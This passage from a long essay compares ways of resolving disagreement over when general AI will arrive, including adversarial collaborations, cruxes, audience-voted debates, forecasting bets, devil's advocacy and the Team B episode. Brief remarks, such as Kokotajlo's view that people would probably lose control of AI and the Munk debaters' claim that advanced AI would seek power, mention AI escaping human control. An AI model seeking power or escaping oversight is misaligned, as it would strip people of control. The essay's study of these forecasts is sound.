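Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended participants for the concerned group and reading for the sceptics. It had already published arguments that AI could be transformative and dangerous, so it was not neutral. Its staff may have chosen unusually good advocates or people who shared its view, and either would make the concerned group unrepresentative. The extra reading should, if anything, have pushed the sceptics towards concern. They barely changed their views, so bias in the reading doesn't explain the main result.

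The definition of catastrophe was also narrow. In a comment on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt called the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. He thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. The ratio between the groups shrank but the gap in percentage points grew, so a broader definition would not have removed the disagreement.

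Even the best crux had a wording problem. Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that one of the crux's criteria was much harder than the others for models that need specialised hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers. If a model met all the other criteria but not that one, the question would resolve "no", and concerned participants might reasonably not be reassured.

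### Combining several cruxes

The institute's Conditional Trees project uses AI experts' forecasts to build a branching set of questions that is as informative as possible about AI risk. Each branch shows what a forecaster would think after a particular sequence of events.

Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives a 30% chance of general AI by 2031. She thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will at least triple the speed of AI research by the end of 2027. Her forecast for general AI would rise to 55% if it did and fall to about 13% if it didn't. If the answer is yes, the next question is whether AI can complete month-long software projects by the end of 2028. She gives this a 60% chance, and her forecast would rise to 75% if it happened and fall to 25% if it didn't. If the first answer is no, the second question can be different, because the most useful question depends on what has already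 happened.

A tree quickly becomes demanding as questions are added. Three yes-or-no questions in a row have eight possible endings, and the forecaster needs a considered probability for each. Many of these endings are worlds she thinks unlikely and has never imagined in detail.

AI could take over some of this work. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, uses AI in a dispute among psychologists. Such disputes suit adversarial collaboration because opponents can design and run an experiment. In disputes about general AI, the obvious use would be to suggest and word cruxes, which took the institute's staff and participants weeks. Asking AI to estimate how much each crux matters would be riskier because it requires conditional forecasts, where AI forecasters have been weakest.

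### Opponents who agreed about the next few years

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop where people from rival camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future. They included Thomas Larsen, who expects AI to transform the world within a decade, and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan. The participants were surprised that they couldn't find any strong disagreements.

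Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had attended, then brought together Larsen, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor to write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI built and deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all.

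They also agreed that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. (Ten months later, Astra got a near-perfect score on it with one harness.) Yet none of them would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. All thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

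This agreement makes the dispute harder to settle. If both camps expect high test scores and unreliable products, neither outcome is evidence for one camp over the other. Much of what they agree on is also too vague to score, because the writers called outcomes "possible" without giving probabilities. Two people can agree that something is possible when one thinks it 10% likely and the other 80%.

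They did identify where they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor believe strong AGI can't be developed in the lab alone and will need a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. Kokotajlo's side expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed or was no longer useful. They also concede they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself recursively. These two concessions come closer to Kahneman's rule than anything else in the essay, although neither includes a probability.

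The two sides may already agree on less. A year later, Kokotajlo's group gave roughly even odds that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the shared view that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, unless automating the remaining physical tasks takes much longer.

Both camps doubt that they can meet in the middle. The AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor paradigmatic, because recursive self-improvement would overturn the pair's judgements about what AI cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, similarly discusses how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another. An "anti-debate" is meant to make this easier. In Boeree's *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, the two men first argue about regulation in the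 usual way. Each then makes the best case for the other's view and attacks his own, and they look for a solution together. The format could work for timelines too, but participants would need to give forecasts before and after to show whether their views changed.

### RAND's three cruxes

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues sort the dispute about general AI into three cruxes and describe the evidence that would help resolve each.

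| Crux | Question | Most useful evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Is scaling up current methods enough to reach general AI? | Whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle new kinds of problems, causal reasoning and long tasks | Tests struggle to separate general ability from sophisticated pattern-matching |
| Diffusion | How quickly would general AI change the economy? | How far more capable systems cope with regulation, organisations and physical bottlenecks | Today's evidence fits both views |
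| Takeoff | How quickly would AI improve after reaching human level on key tasks? | How much AI research AI automates, and whether the research speeds up | AI companies hold the best data |

Language models, under human direction, wrote most of the review's first draft. Kokotajlo and Narayanan both gave feedback on the review, but neither agreed in advance to change his forecast if the evidence went a certain way. The three questions are therefore candidate cruxes, and nobody has yet measured how much disagreement answering them would resolve.

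Rising benchmark scores can't settle the dispute over capability, because both sides expect them. The evidence has to come from tasks unlike those in the training data. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar environments, favours the view that current methods can generalise. It is weaker evidence about scaling, since it doesn't show how much of the score came from bigger training runs and how much from new techniques. Some sceptics make the stronger claim that current AI can't invent the new methods that general AI would need. If they are right, automating today's research won't produce general AI either.

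Diffusion affects the arrival date of general AI only if the definition includes widespread use. Someone can expect general AI in 2028 and still expect the economy to take decades to adapt. The evidence that Sarma and colleagues cite is mixed and already old. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But in a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, while believing that the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved much since, so the trial is now better evidence that self-reports can be wrong than of what AI can do. Sarma and colleagues doubt that a little more evidence of this kind will settle the question.

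The takeoff crux is the closest to the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo, but people define takeoff in conflicting ways. Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If AI improved very quickly inside a company that had not yet released it, the takeoff could be fast by Bostrom's definition with little effect on the economy.

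Sarma and colleagues also warn that more automation doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. As discoveries get harder, companies may need to automate more and more research just to maintain their current pace. A useful crux would therefore cover the speed of progress, which METR asked about at Anthropic, as well as the share of work that AI does.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners set some thresholds in advance. If AI could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or substantially automated more than half of AI research, planners should revise the assumptions behind later dates for general AI. To turn this into an adversarial collaboration, people on both sides would have to agree what "substantially automated" means and who decides. They would then forecast when AI will reach the threshold, and give their dates for general AI if it does and if it doesn't.

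## Debates before an audience

A staged debate takes an evening, whereas an adversarial collaboration needs weeks of work from opponents who are willing to cooperate. The debate's organisers choose a motion, find speakers for and against it, and invite an audience. The speakers usually make opening statements, respond to each other with a moderator's help, and then sum up. The debate produces a public record of the arguments and sometimes an audience vote.

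The best-known AI debates have been about danger or an intelligence explosion, so their votes are only indirect evidence of what people think about the arrival of general AI. But these debates clearly show what an audience vote measures.

### What a vote swing measures

Some organisers poll the audience before and after the debate to measure the swing, which is the change in the percentage of voters who support the motion. The side that gains more support wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

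On 22 June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a sold-out debate in Toronto on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the research institute Mila argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. Support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, according to the official tally quoted under von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists this as a swing of −3% and a win for the opponents.

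The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. That figure is the net swing, which doesn't show how many people switched sides. A swing of −3 would result if 3% switched to the opponents and nobody switched the other way, but also if 36% switched to the opponents and 33% switched the other way, in which case 69% changed their minds.

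The swing also depends on how many people supported each side at the start. Let p be the share who support the motion beforehand, a the share of those supporters who abandon it, and b the share of opponents who come round to it. Then:

swing = b(1 − p) − ap

Suppose both sides at the Munk debate were equally persuasive, each winning over 10% of the other's supporters. The motion, which started with 67% support, would have gained 3.3 points and lost 6.7, leaving it with 63.6%, which rounds to the official result of 64%. The side that starts ahead has more supporters to lose, so two evenly matched teams would produce the defeat that was recorded. To compare the speakers fairly, organisers would have to track individual voters and publish the share of each side's supporters who switched.

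Von Wendt reports that the voting system failed at the end of the debate, so the audience voted later by email, which made the count unreliable. The first figure announced for support was 61%. If 40% of the motion's supporters and 46% of its opponents had replied, support would have appeared to fall from 67% to 64% even if nobody had changed their mind. Before the debate, 92% of the audience said they were open to persuasion, which the moderator thought might be a record for the series, but the vote doesn't show how many of them were persuaded.

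A vote also groups together people with very different forecasts. By von Wendt's account, LeCun thought that superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future but that people would keep it under control, while Mitchell thought AI would stay below human level for a long time. Someone who expected general AI within ten years and trusted its makers could therefore vote the same way as someone who expected it in a century.

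### Persuasion and truth

Even a perfect count would measure only persuasion. Suppose a debate moves a listener from 50% to 70% on whether general AI will arrive by 2030. Her Brier score would improve from 0.25 to 0.09 if it arrives and worsen to 0.49 if it doesn't, but the organisers would record the same change in both cases.

A real audience's views on the risk from AI shifted in a similar way in March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a public event at Harvard for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

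The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before-and-after answers of 89 of them. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, most of them 15 or 20 points wide, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

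| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave similar estimates to people who didn't. Afterwards, those less familiar with the arguments were more worried. A speaker can therefore shift estimates more by choosing an audience new to the subject. The fall in experts' estimates is weak evidence because it comes from only two people.

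Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. They compared the split among the 35 people who changed their answers with what a fair coin would produce:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

This is strong evidence that people who changed their answers tended to move upwards, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous. To judge that, one would have to know how much more probable the shift was if AI is dangerous than if it isn't, and a good speaker might well persuade newcomers in either case. The audience also became more confident, especially those who had been less familiar with the subject. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had in fact updated their beliefs, but a persuasive argument would also make people more confident if it were mistaken.

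The audience was unusual too. Its median estimate before the event was 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though that question didn't ask them to assume unimpeded development. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report more concern after the talk. Soares was also studying the effect of his own speech, and he had no opponent on stage. (Experiments comparing debate with a single advocate come later.)

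### Debates without a vote

In 2011 the trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. The question was whether AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, according to a sponsor's note in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026). Ten years later, Yudkowsky argued that events had fit his view better than Hanson's. A critic replied that the predictions were too loose to count as a track record.

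Jane Street planned a panel on the same question in San Francisco in October 2026, with Kokotajlo, Erdil, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Ron Minsky, who co-leads the firm's technology group, was to host. No recording or report of the panel seems to be public.

Kokotajlo and Erdil went on record in November, and their host, Patel, who had expected a debate, was surprised by how much they agreed on. Kokotajlo's forecast of an intelligence explosion before 2029 was above 50% and Erdil's was about 20%, though Erdil's own words were 10 to 20% over the next three years. Both thought the difference was not huge and that society needed a workable plan either way. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a global treaty on superintelligence. They disagreed about how well powerful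 AIs would treat people, and Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development.

For 2027, Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Patel summarises Kokotajlo's prediction for the same year as superintelligence.

Kokotajlo was more cautious near the start of the conversation, when he called full automation of AI research in 2027 slightly more likely than not and thought that a large acceleration would probably follow. If those phrases mean 55% and 70%, the chance of both is about 39%, and superintelligence would still have to arrive before the end of the year. Patel had also introduced him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected this, saying that people would probably lose control of AI unless the companies slowed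 down substantially.

Erdil's predictions are easier to check, but someone would have to decide what counts as beating a game and how much practice the AI may have. They are also poor tests of the disagreement, because Kokotajlo presumably expects AI to manage these things too, so success would favour neither man.

### What narrowed the gap

Erdil had changed his views substantially before the conversation. In 2025 he and his business partner Tamay Besiroglu expected general AI in 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion implausible, according to the description of their podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* covers another discussion, in which Erdil's median date for American economic growth above 5% a year was about 2055 to 2060. By November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040, and he no longer thought an intelligence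 explosion implausible.

But Kokotajlo had also moved his dates earlier, from 2030 for strong AGI to 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. These dates are for different events, so subtracting one from another gives only a rough idea of the gap. The two men still seem more than a decade apart on when AI will transform the economy, much as they were before.

The gap is substantial even within the short period for which both men gave a probability. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as 60%, his odds are 3 to 2 in favour of an explosion and Erdil's are 4 to 1 against, so Erdil would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1 to reach Kokotajlo's view. The gap looks small partly because comparing probabilities for the same short period hides how far apart their later dates are.

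A 20% chance is enough to justify making a plan. A pause requires giving up far more, so the difference between 20% and 60% could matter much more when deciding whether to pause.

### The premises behind the disagreement

The main dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil, over what automating AI research would lead to, is about causes. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, suggests that this is typical of arguments about AI. The researchers used several language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into four kinds of premise. The examples here apply those categories to general AI:

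| Premise | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | General AI has to be able to do physical work |
| Factual | AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies |
| Causal | Automating AI research will make it much faster |
| Moral | Delaying useful technology is worse than accepting some risk |

The study found that disputes about existential risk depended on causal premises about whether people can design a complex system to behave as they want or whether its behaviour emerges in ways they didn't plan. The Munk debate fits this finding well, as LeCun expected people to build docile AI, while Bengio and Tegmark expected advanced AI to seek power. Disputes about jobs depended on whether theories based on past technologies still apply. Moral values played little part in either kind of dispute.

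Podcast guests may leave out moral premises that they think everyone shares, so the study could understate moral disagreement. The study also concerns arguments about risk. Definitions probably matter more in arguments about when general AI will arrive, as the survey results on tasks and occupations suggest. But if causal premises are the main problem, an audience vote is a poor way to find them, because voters don't have to give reasons.

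A moderator's question can bring out reasons a forecast might fail. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers to imagine that superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036 and to give the most likely technical reason. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra suggested that AI might master everything people turn into a benchmark without generalising to the real world, though he thought this unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a cycle in which each new model looks like general AI until people have used it for a month. He thought the cycle might repeat more often than people expect, because a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make the person 100 times as productive. People could look for evidence of either problem well before 2036.

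### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about whether AI would transform the world suddenly, as Yudkowsky expected, or more smoothly. They had trouble finding anything to bet on, though they did find a way to test part of their disagreement. One bet they considered was whether the world economy would double over a four-year period before the world ended, but Christiano noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win it until just before the end.

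Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad for their bet, an annual contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, in one of those years.

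He measured the credit for a correct forecast in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Treating Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%:

If an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

If no AI wins gold: log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

Yudkowsky could win more because he gave the less likely outcome a higher probability than Christiano did. Silver or bronze would earn him nothing, since Christiano thought those medals much more likely.

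Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Kahneman asked for this kind of advance commitment, which most public debates do not produce.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported a silver-level result, which didn't count under the terms of the bet. In mid-July 2025, traders in the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance of gold by the end of that year at only 45%. About a week later, OpenAI announced a gold-medal score, and Google followed with Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Willison noted in a post with the same title that both companies' systems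 scored 35 out of 42 by solving the first five problems. Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve "yes". Neither system solved the sixth problem, so these results didn't contradict his 4% forecast.

Yudkowsky won because his forecast was less inaccurate, with a Brier score of about 0.71 against about 0.85 for Christiano. Both scores were far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50%. One bit means that an observer who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano at first suggested that, then agreed it was too much because neither had thought about the question very carefully. One reader proposed a factor of 1.05 instead.

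The result also settled little of the original argument. Christiano had warned beforehand that it would be weak evidence about whether AI progress is smooth, because few people had been investing in mathematical AI and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. After the market resolved, a reader said they had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement. One bet is too few to settle such an argument, and Christiano had wanted more.

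By the same formula, an observer could learn more from Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts. Kokotajlo would gain about 1.6 bits if an intelligence explosion comes before 2029, and Erdil would gain 1 bit if it doesn't. But they have not named anyone to judge whether an AI is more competent than every human expert, whereas an Olympiad medal has a published score threshold.

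## Devil's advocates and red teams inside organisations

Debates and bets need people who already disagree. Inside an AI company or a government office, most people may share a view about when general AI will arrive, and the few who don't may keep quiet. The organisation can then appoint somebody to disagree. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts that the Catholic Church did this from 1587 to 1983. Its devil's advocate argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by calling the candidate's miracles fraudulent.

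Suppose a company bases its spending plan on general AI arriving by the end of 2028. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup identifies and attacks the assumptions behind the plan, and the planners defend or revise it. The advocate doesn't have to propose another date.

In dialectical inquiry, a second group reverses the plan's assumptions and builds a rival plan on the reversed ones, perhaps a plan for general AI arriving in 2045. The two groups debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep, and then write a new plan. Cosier calls the need to specify an alternative a fundamental difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy.

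A red team with its own access to the evidence, such as internal test results, can draw its own conclusions and notice omissions that someone who reads only the plan would miss.

### What appointed critics achieve

In a 1986 laboratory experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus-seeking in groups. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus-seeking did, and dialectical inquiry led to the best assumptions. But people in the consensus groups were happier with their group's decision and more eager to keep working together.

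Schweiger and Sandberg (*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, 1989) found that groups using either method also performed better than the average of their own members. The arguments apparently helped the groups use what their members knew.

It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. This time devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, although the groups took longer. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, had already warned that the design of the task could bias such comparisons. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better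 decisions than an expert's unchallenged advice, but that the case for dialectical inquiry was weaker.

A practical advantage of dialectical inquiry for AI forecasts is that it produces a rival date that people can later score, whereas a devil's advocate can win every argument without giving anyone a better forecast.

An appointed critic can also help group members share what they know. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon gave each team member a clue that nobody else had, so the team could find the best answer only by combining the clues. Roberto (2012) explains that in some teams one member had to question assumptions and encourage the others to think differently. Those teams made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, but had more personal conflict. AI companies face a similar problem when engineers know how often a model fails, sales staff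 know what customers use it for, and neither group has told the forecasters.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

These experiments mostly compared having an appointed critic with having none. Nemeth wanted to know whether an appointed critic works as well as someone who sincerely disagrees.

In her first experiment, four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much money to award in a personal injury case. All four favoured a low award. The messages each person saw came from the experimenters. Some participants saw only agreement, while others saw one group member argue for a high award. Those who saw the disagreement learned either that she believed in the high award or that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both cases.

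Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts in support of their original position.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that the first advocate believed what she was arguing and that the second believed the opposite, but didn't know what the third believed. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with scripted dissent, and participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the devil's advocates. The advocate known to believe her arguments did no better than the other two.

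Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to somebody playing a part because they can't persuade that person to change position. They may also treat the objections as a test to pass, and feel surer of their own view after answering them.

These results are compatible with the finding that devil's advocates improve decisions, because Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether people reached the right answer. The scripts kept the arguments equal, but they also prevented the advocate from doing what a good advocate would do, which is to answer what a participant had just said.

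Later experiments also favoured real disagreement. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups began in agreement and others were split, and some of each used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and a real split reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision in which nobody could identify the best candidate from their own information. Real disagreement improved the groups' decisions.

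Genuine dissent and an assigned devil's advocate may work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when their members disagreed at the start and they also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the formal role made it easier for people with real doubts to speak.

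An organisation that wants to test its AI forecast should therefore first ask its staff privately for their own dates, as Kahneman did with his textbook team. Someone whose date is very different is a better critic than a colleague who has to pretend to disagree.

### Team B

A red team can have excellent evidence and still fail if its sponsors choose members for the conclusions those members already hold. The United States ran such a red team in 1976. Each year its intelligence agencies wrote a joint estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, thought these estimates were too complacent.

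The board had some reason to think so. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA, reports that the 1964 estimate predicted 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970; the actual number was 1,371.

William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted the board's first request for a rival analysis in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to one the next year. Pulcini explains in *Breaking the ONE* that by then President Ford faced a challenge from hardliners in his own party. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that members of the board had taken an active part in choosing the outside experts.

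These experts formed three teams. Two worked on technical questions, and the Senate committee considered their exchange with the agencies' analysts useful. The third, the one most people call "Team B", studied Soviet objectives under the Harvard professor Richard Pipes. In its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the team acknowledged that its members had been chosen for their "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Their task was to find out "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than officially estimated.

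Team B had at most twelve weeks. The minutes of the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) list three people it was considering asking to criticise its draft, all from its own side. Albert Wohlstetter had written a 1974 article that strengthened the board's case against the estimates, and Edward Teller and John Foster had evaluated the estimates for the board.

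| What Team B expected or suspected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | The Soviet Union had 235 |
| The economy would not hold back the growth of Soviet nuclear forces | Growth in military spending had just slowed to about 2% a year, and spending on weapons was almost flat |
| The Soviet Union might already have deployed new systems for detecting submarines | No such threat appeared |
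| Within ten years, Soviet leaders might expect enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests | Ten years later, Mikhail Gorbachev was calling for radical disarmament |

Team B's argument about submarines shows how a team can treat a lack of evidence as a reason for alarm. The team found it "difficult to understand" why the Soviet Union had no new detection system after so much research, and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one unseen. But if American intelligence had any chance of spotting such a system, failing to spot one made its existence less likely.

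Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. He may have been biased, since he was writing for the agency that Team B had attacked, but the number of bombers can be checked without relying on his judgement.

Team B's errors took years to become clear. In 1978, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan observed that its view had gone "from heresy to respectability". Official estimates from 1977 to 1980 overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, as Team B had, and analysts recognised the mistake only in 1983. Other experts' agreement in the first few years was therefore a poor test of whether Team B was right. The exercise still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of the report and argues that some of the analytical faults it describes persist.

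The Senate committee judged the process rather than the accuracy of the forecasts. It concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. It also blamed the intelligence agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to argue with prestigious and articulate opponents.

Moynihan replied that a team meant to challenge the official view should naturally consist of people who doubt it. He pointed out that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the "missile gap", an earlier exaggeration of Soviet strength. This is a good defence of choosing sincere dissenters, and it fits the experiments, but readers should then treat the team's report as one side's case. Suppose such a team had a 95% chance of writing an alarming report if the threat was real and a 90% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio of its verdict would be 95/90, or about 1.06, so the verdict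 alone should change almost nobody's mind, and readers would have to judge the specific evidence.

The same problem could arise with AI. A company that wants investors to believe general AI will arrive soon could pick enthusiasts for its red team, and a ministry that wants to avoid spending money could pick sceptics. The question the team is asked also matters. Clever people can argue well both for and against general AI arriving in 2028, so a red team should have to give a probability.

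### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts can challenge their own views using analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst makes a table with the possible answers along the top and the evidence down the side, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each answer, and prefers the answer with the least evidence against it.

For general AI, the possible answers might be arrival by the end of 2028, between 2029 and 2040, and later or never. The table shows clearly when a piece of evidence, such as a record benchmark score, fits all three and so can't help to choose between them.

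Trials of the method have had disappointing results. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced people's bias towards their first answer, but only among people with no experience as analysts. In 2018, David Mandel and colleagues compared intelligence analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same cohort who had not. The trained analysts were better at assessing which information was useful, but the untrained ones gave slightly more accurate probabilities. A related paper by Mandeep Dhami and colleagues reported that trained analysts had skipped some of the steps, which may partly explain the poor results.

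Mandel and colleagues had much more success with simple arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up correctly and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%.

Counting the evidence against each answer is also unreliable when several items share a cause, as benchmark scores often do. An analyst who uses the table for AI forecasts should group such items before counting them.

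### Two briefs for a two-year forecast

Suppose that in December 2026 a company's planners give a 60% chance that general AI will arrive by the end of 2028, while a ministry's planners give 5%. Both use the LEAP survey's threshold, which covers non-physical work and requires the system to be on sale. Each group could give its devil's advocate a brief like this:

| | Attack on the company's 60% | Attack on the ministry's 5% |
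|---|---|---|
| Assumptions to attack | Faster progress on well-specified research tasks will carry over to all research. An AI that is excellent at research will soon be excellent at every other office job. | Slow adoption of past technologies means general AI will arrive late, even though the threshold requires only that it be on sale. Today's errors will last at least two more years. |
| Evidence to request | Failure rates in many occupations, not just programming. Results on vague projects that take weeks. Estimates of the research speed-up with and without other companies' models. | The ministry's past predictions about AI and how they turned out. Error rates of successive models on the same office tasks. A named obstacle, with an estimate of how long it will take to remove. |
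| Successful attack | An assumption fails, and the company had agreed beforehand that its forecast would then fall to 43% or lower. | An assumption fails, and the ministry had agreed beforehand that its forecast would then rise to 10% or higher. |

As in an adversarial collaboration, each group first writes down, for each assumption, what it would forecast if that assumption were false. A judge acceptable to both the group and the advocate then decides only whether the assumptions hold.

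Both attacks need evidence of nearly the same strength, with a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 1. The company's 60% forecast means odds of 3 to 2, and halving them gives 3 to 4, or 43%, a fall of 17 percentage points. The ministry's 5% forecast means odds of 1 to 19, and doubling them gives 2 to 19, or about 10%, a rise of only 5 points.

Neither brief asks the advocate to prove the opposite forecast. Either advocate can succeed even if general AI by 2028 remains quite likely, in the company's case, or improbable, in the ministry's. A failed attack supports the forecast only if the advocate had the time, skill and access to find a real fault.

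Outsiders struggle most to get access. METR had some access at Anthropic, but used it to measure the pace of AI research, not to challenge a forecast of general AI. AI companies and governments may privately run exercises to test their own forecasts. If they do, publishing the brief, the names of the people who chose the critics, and the forecasts from before and after the exercise would let outsiders judge whether the critics had a real chance of changing the forecast.

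## Public attacks on forecasting models, and prizes for them

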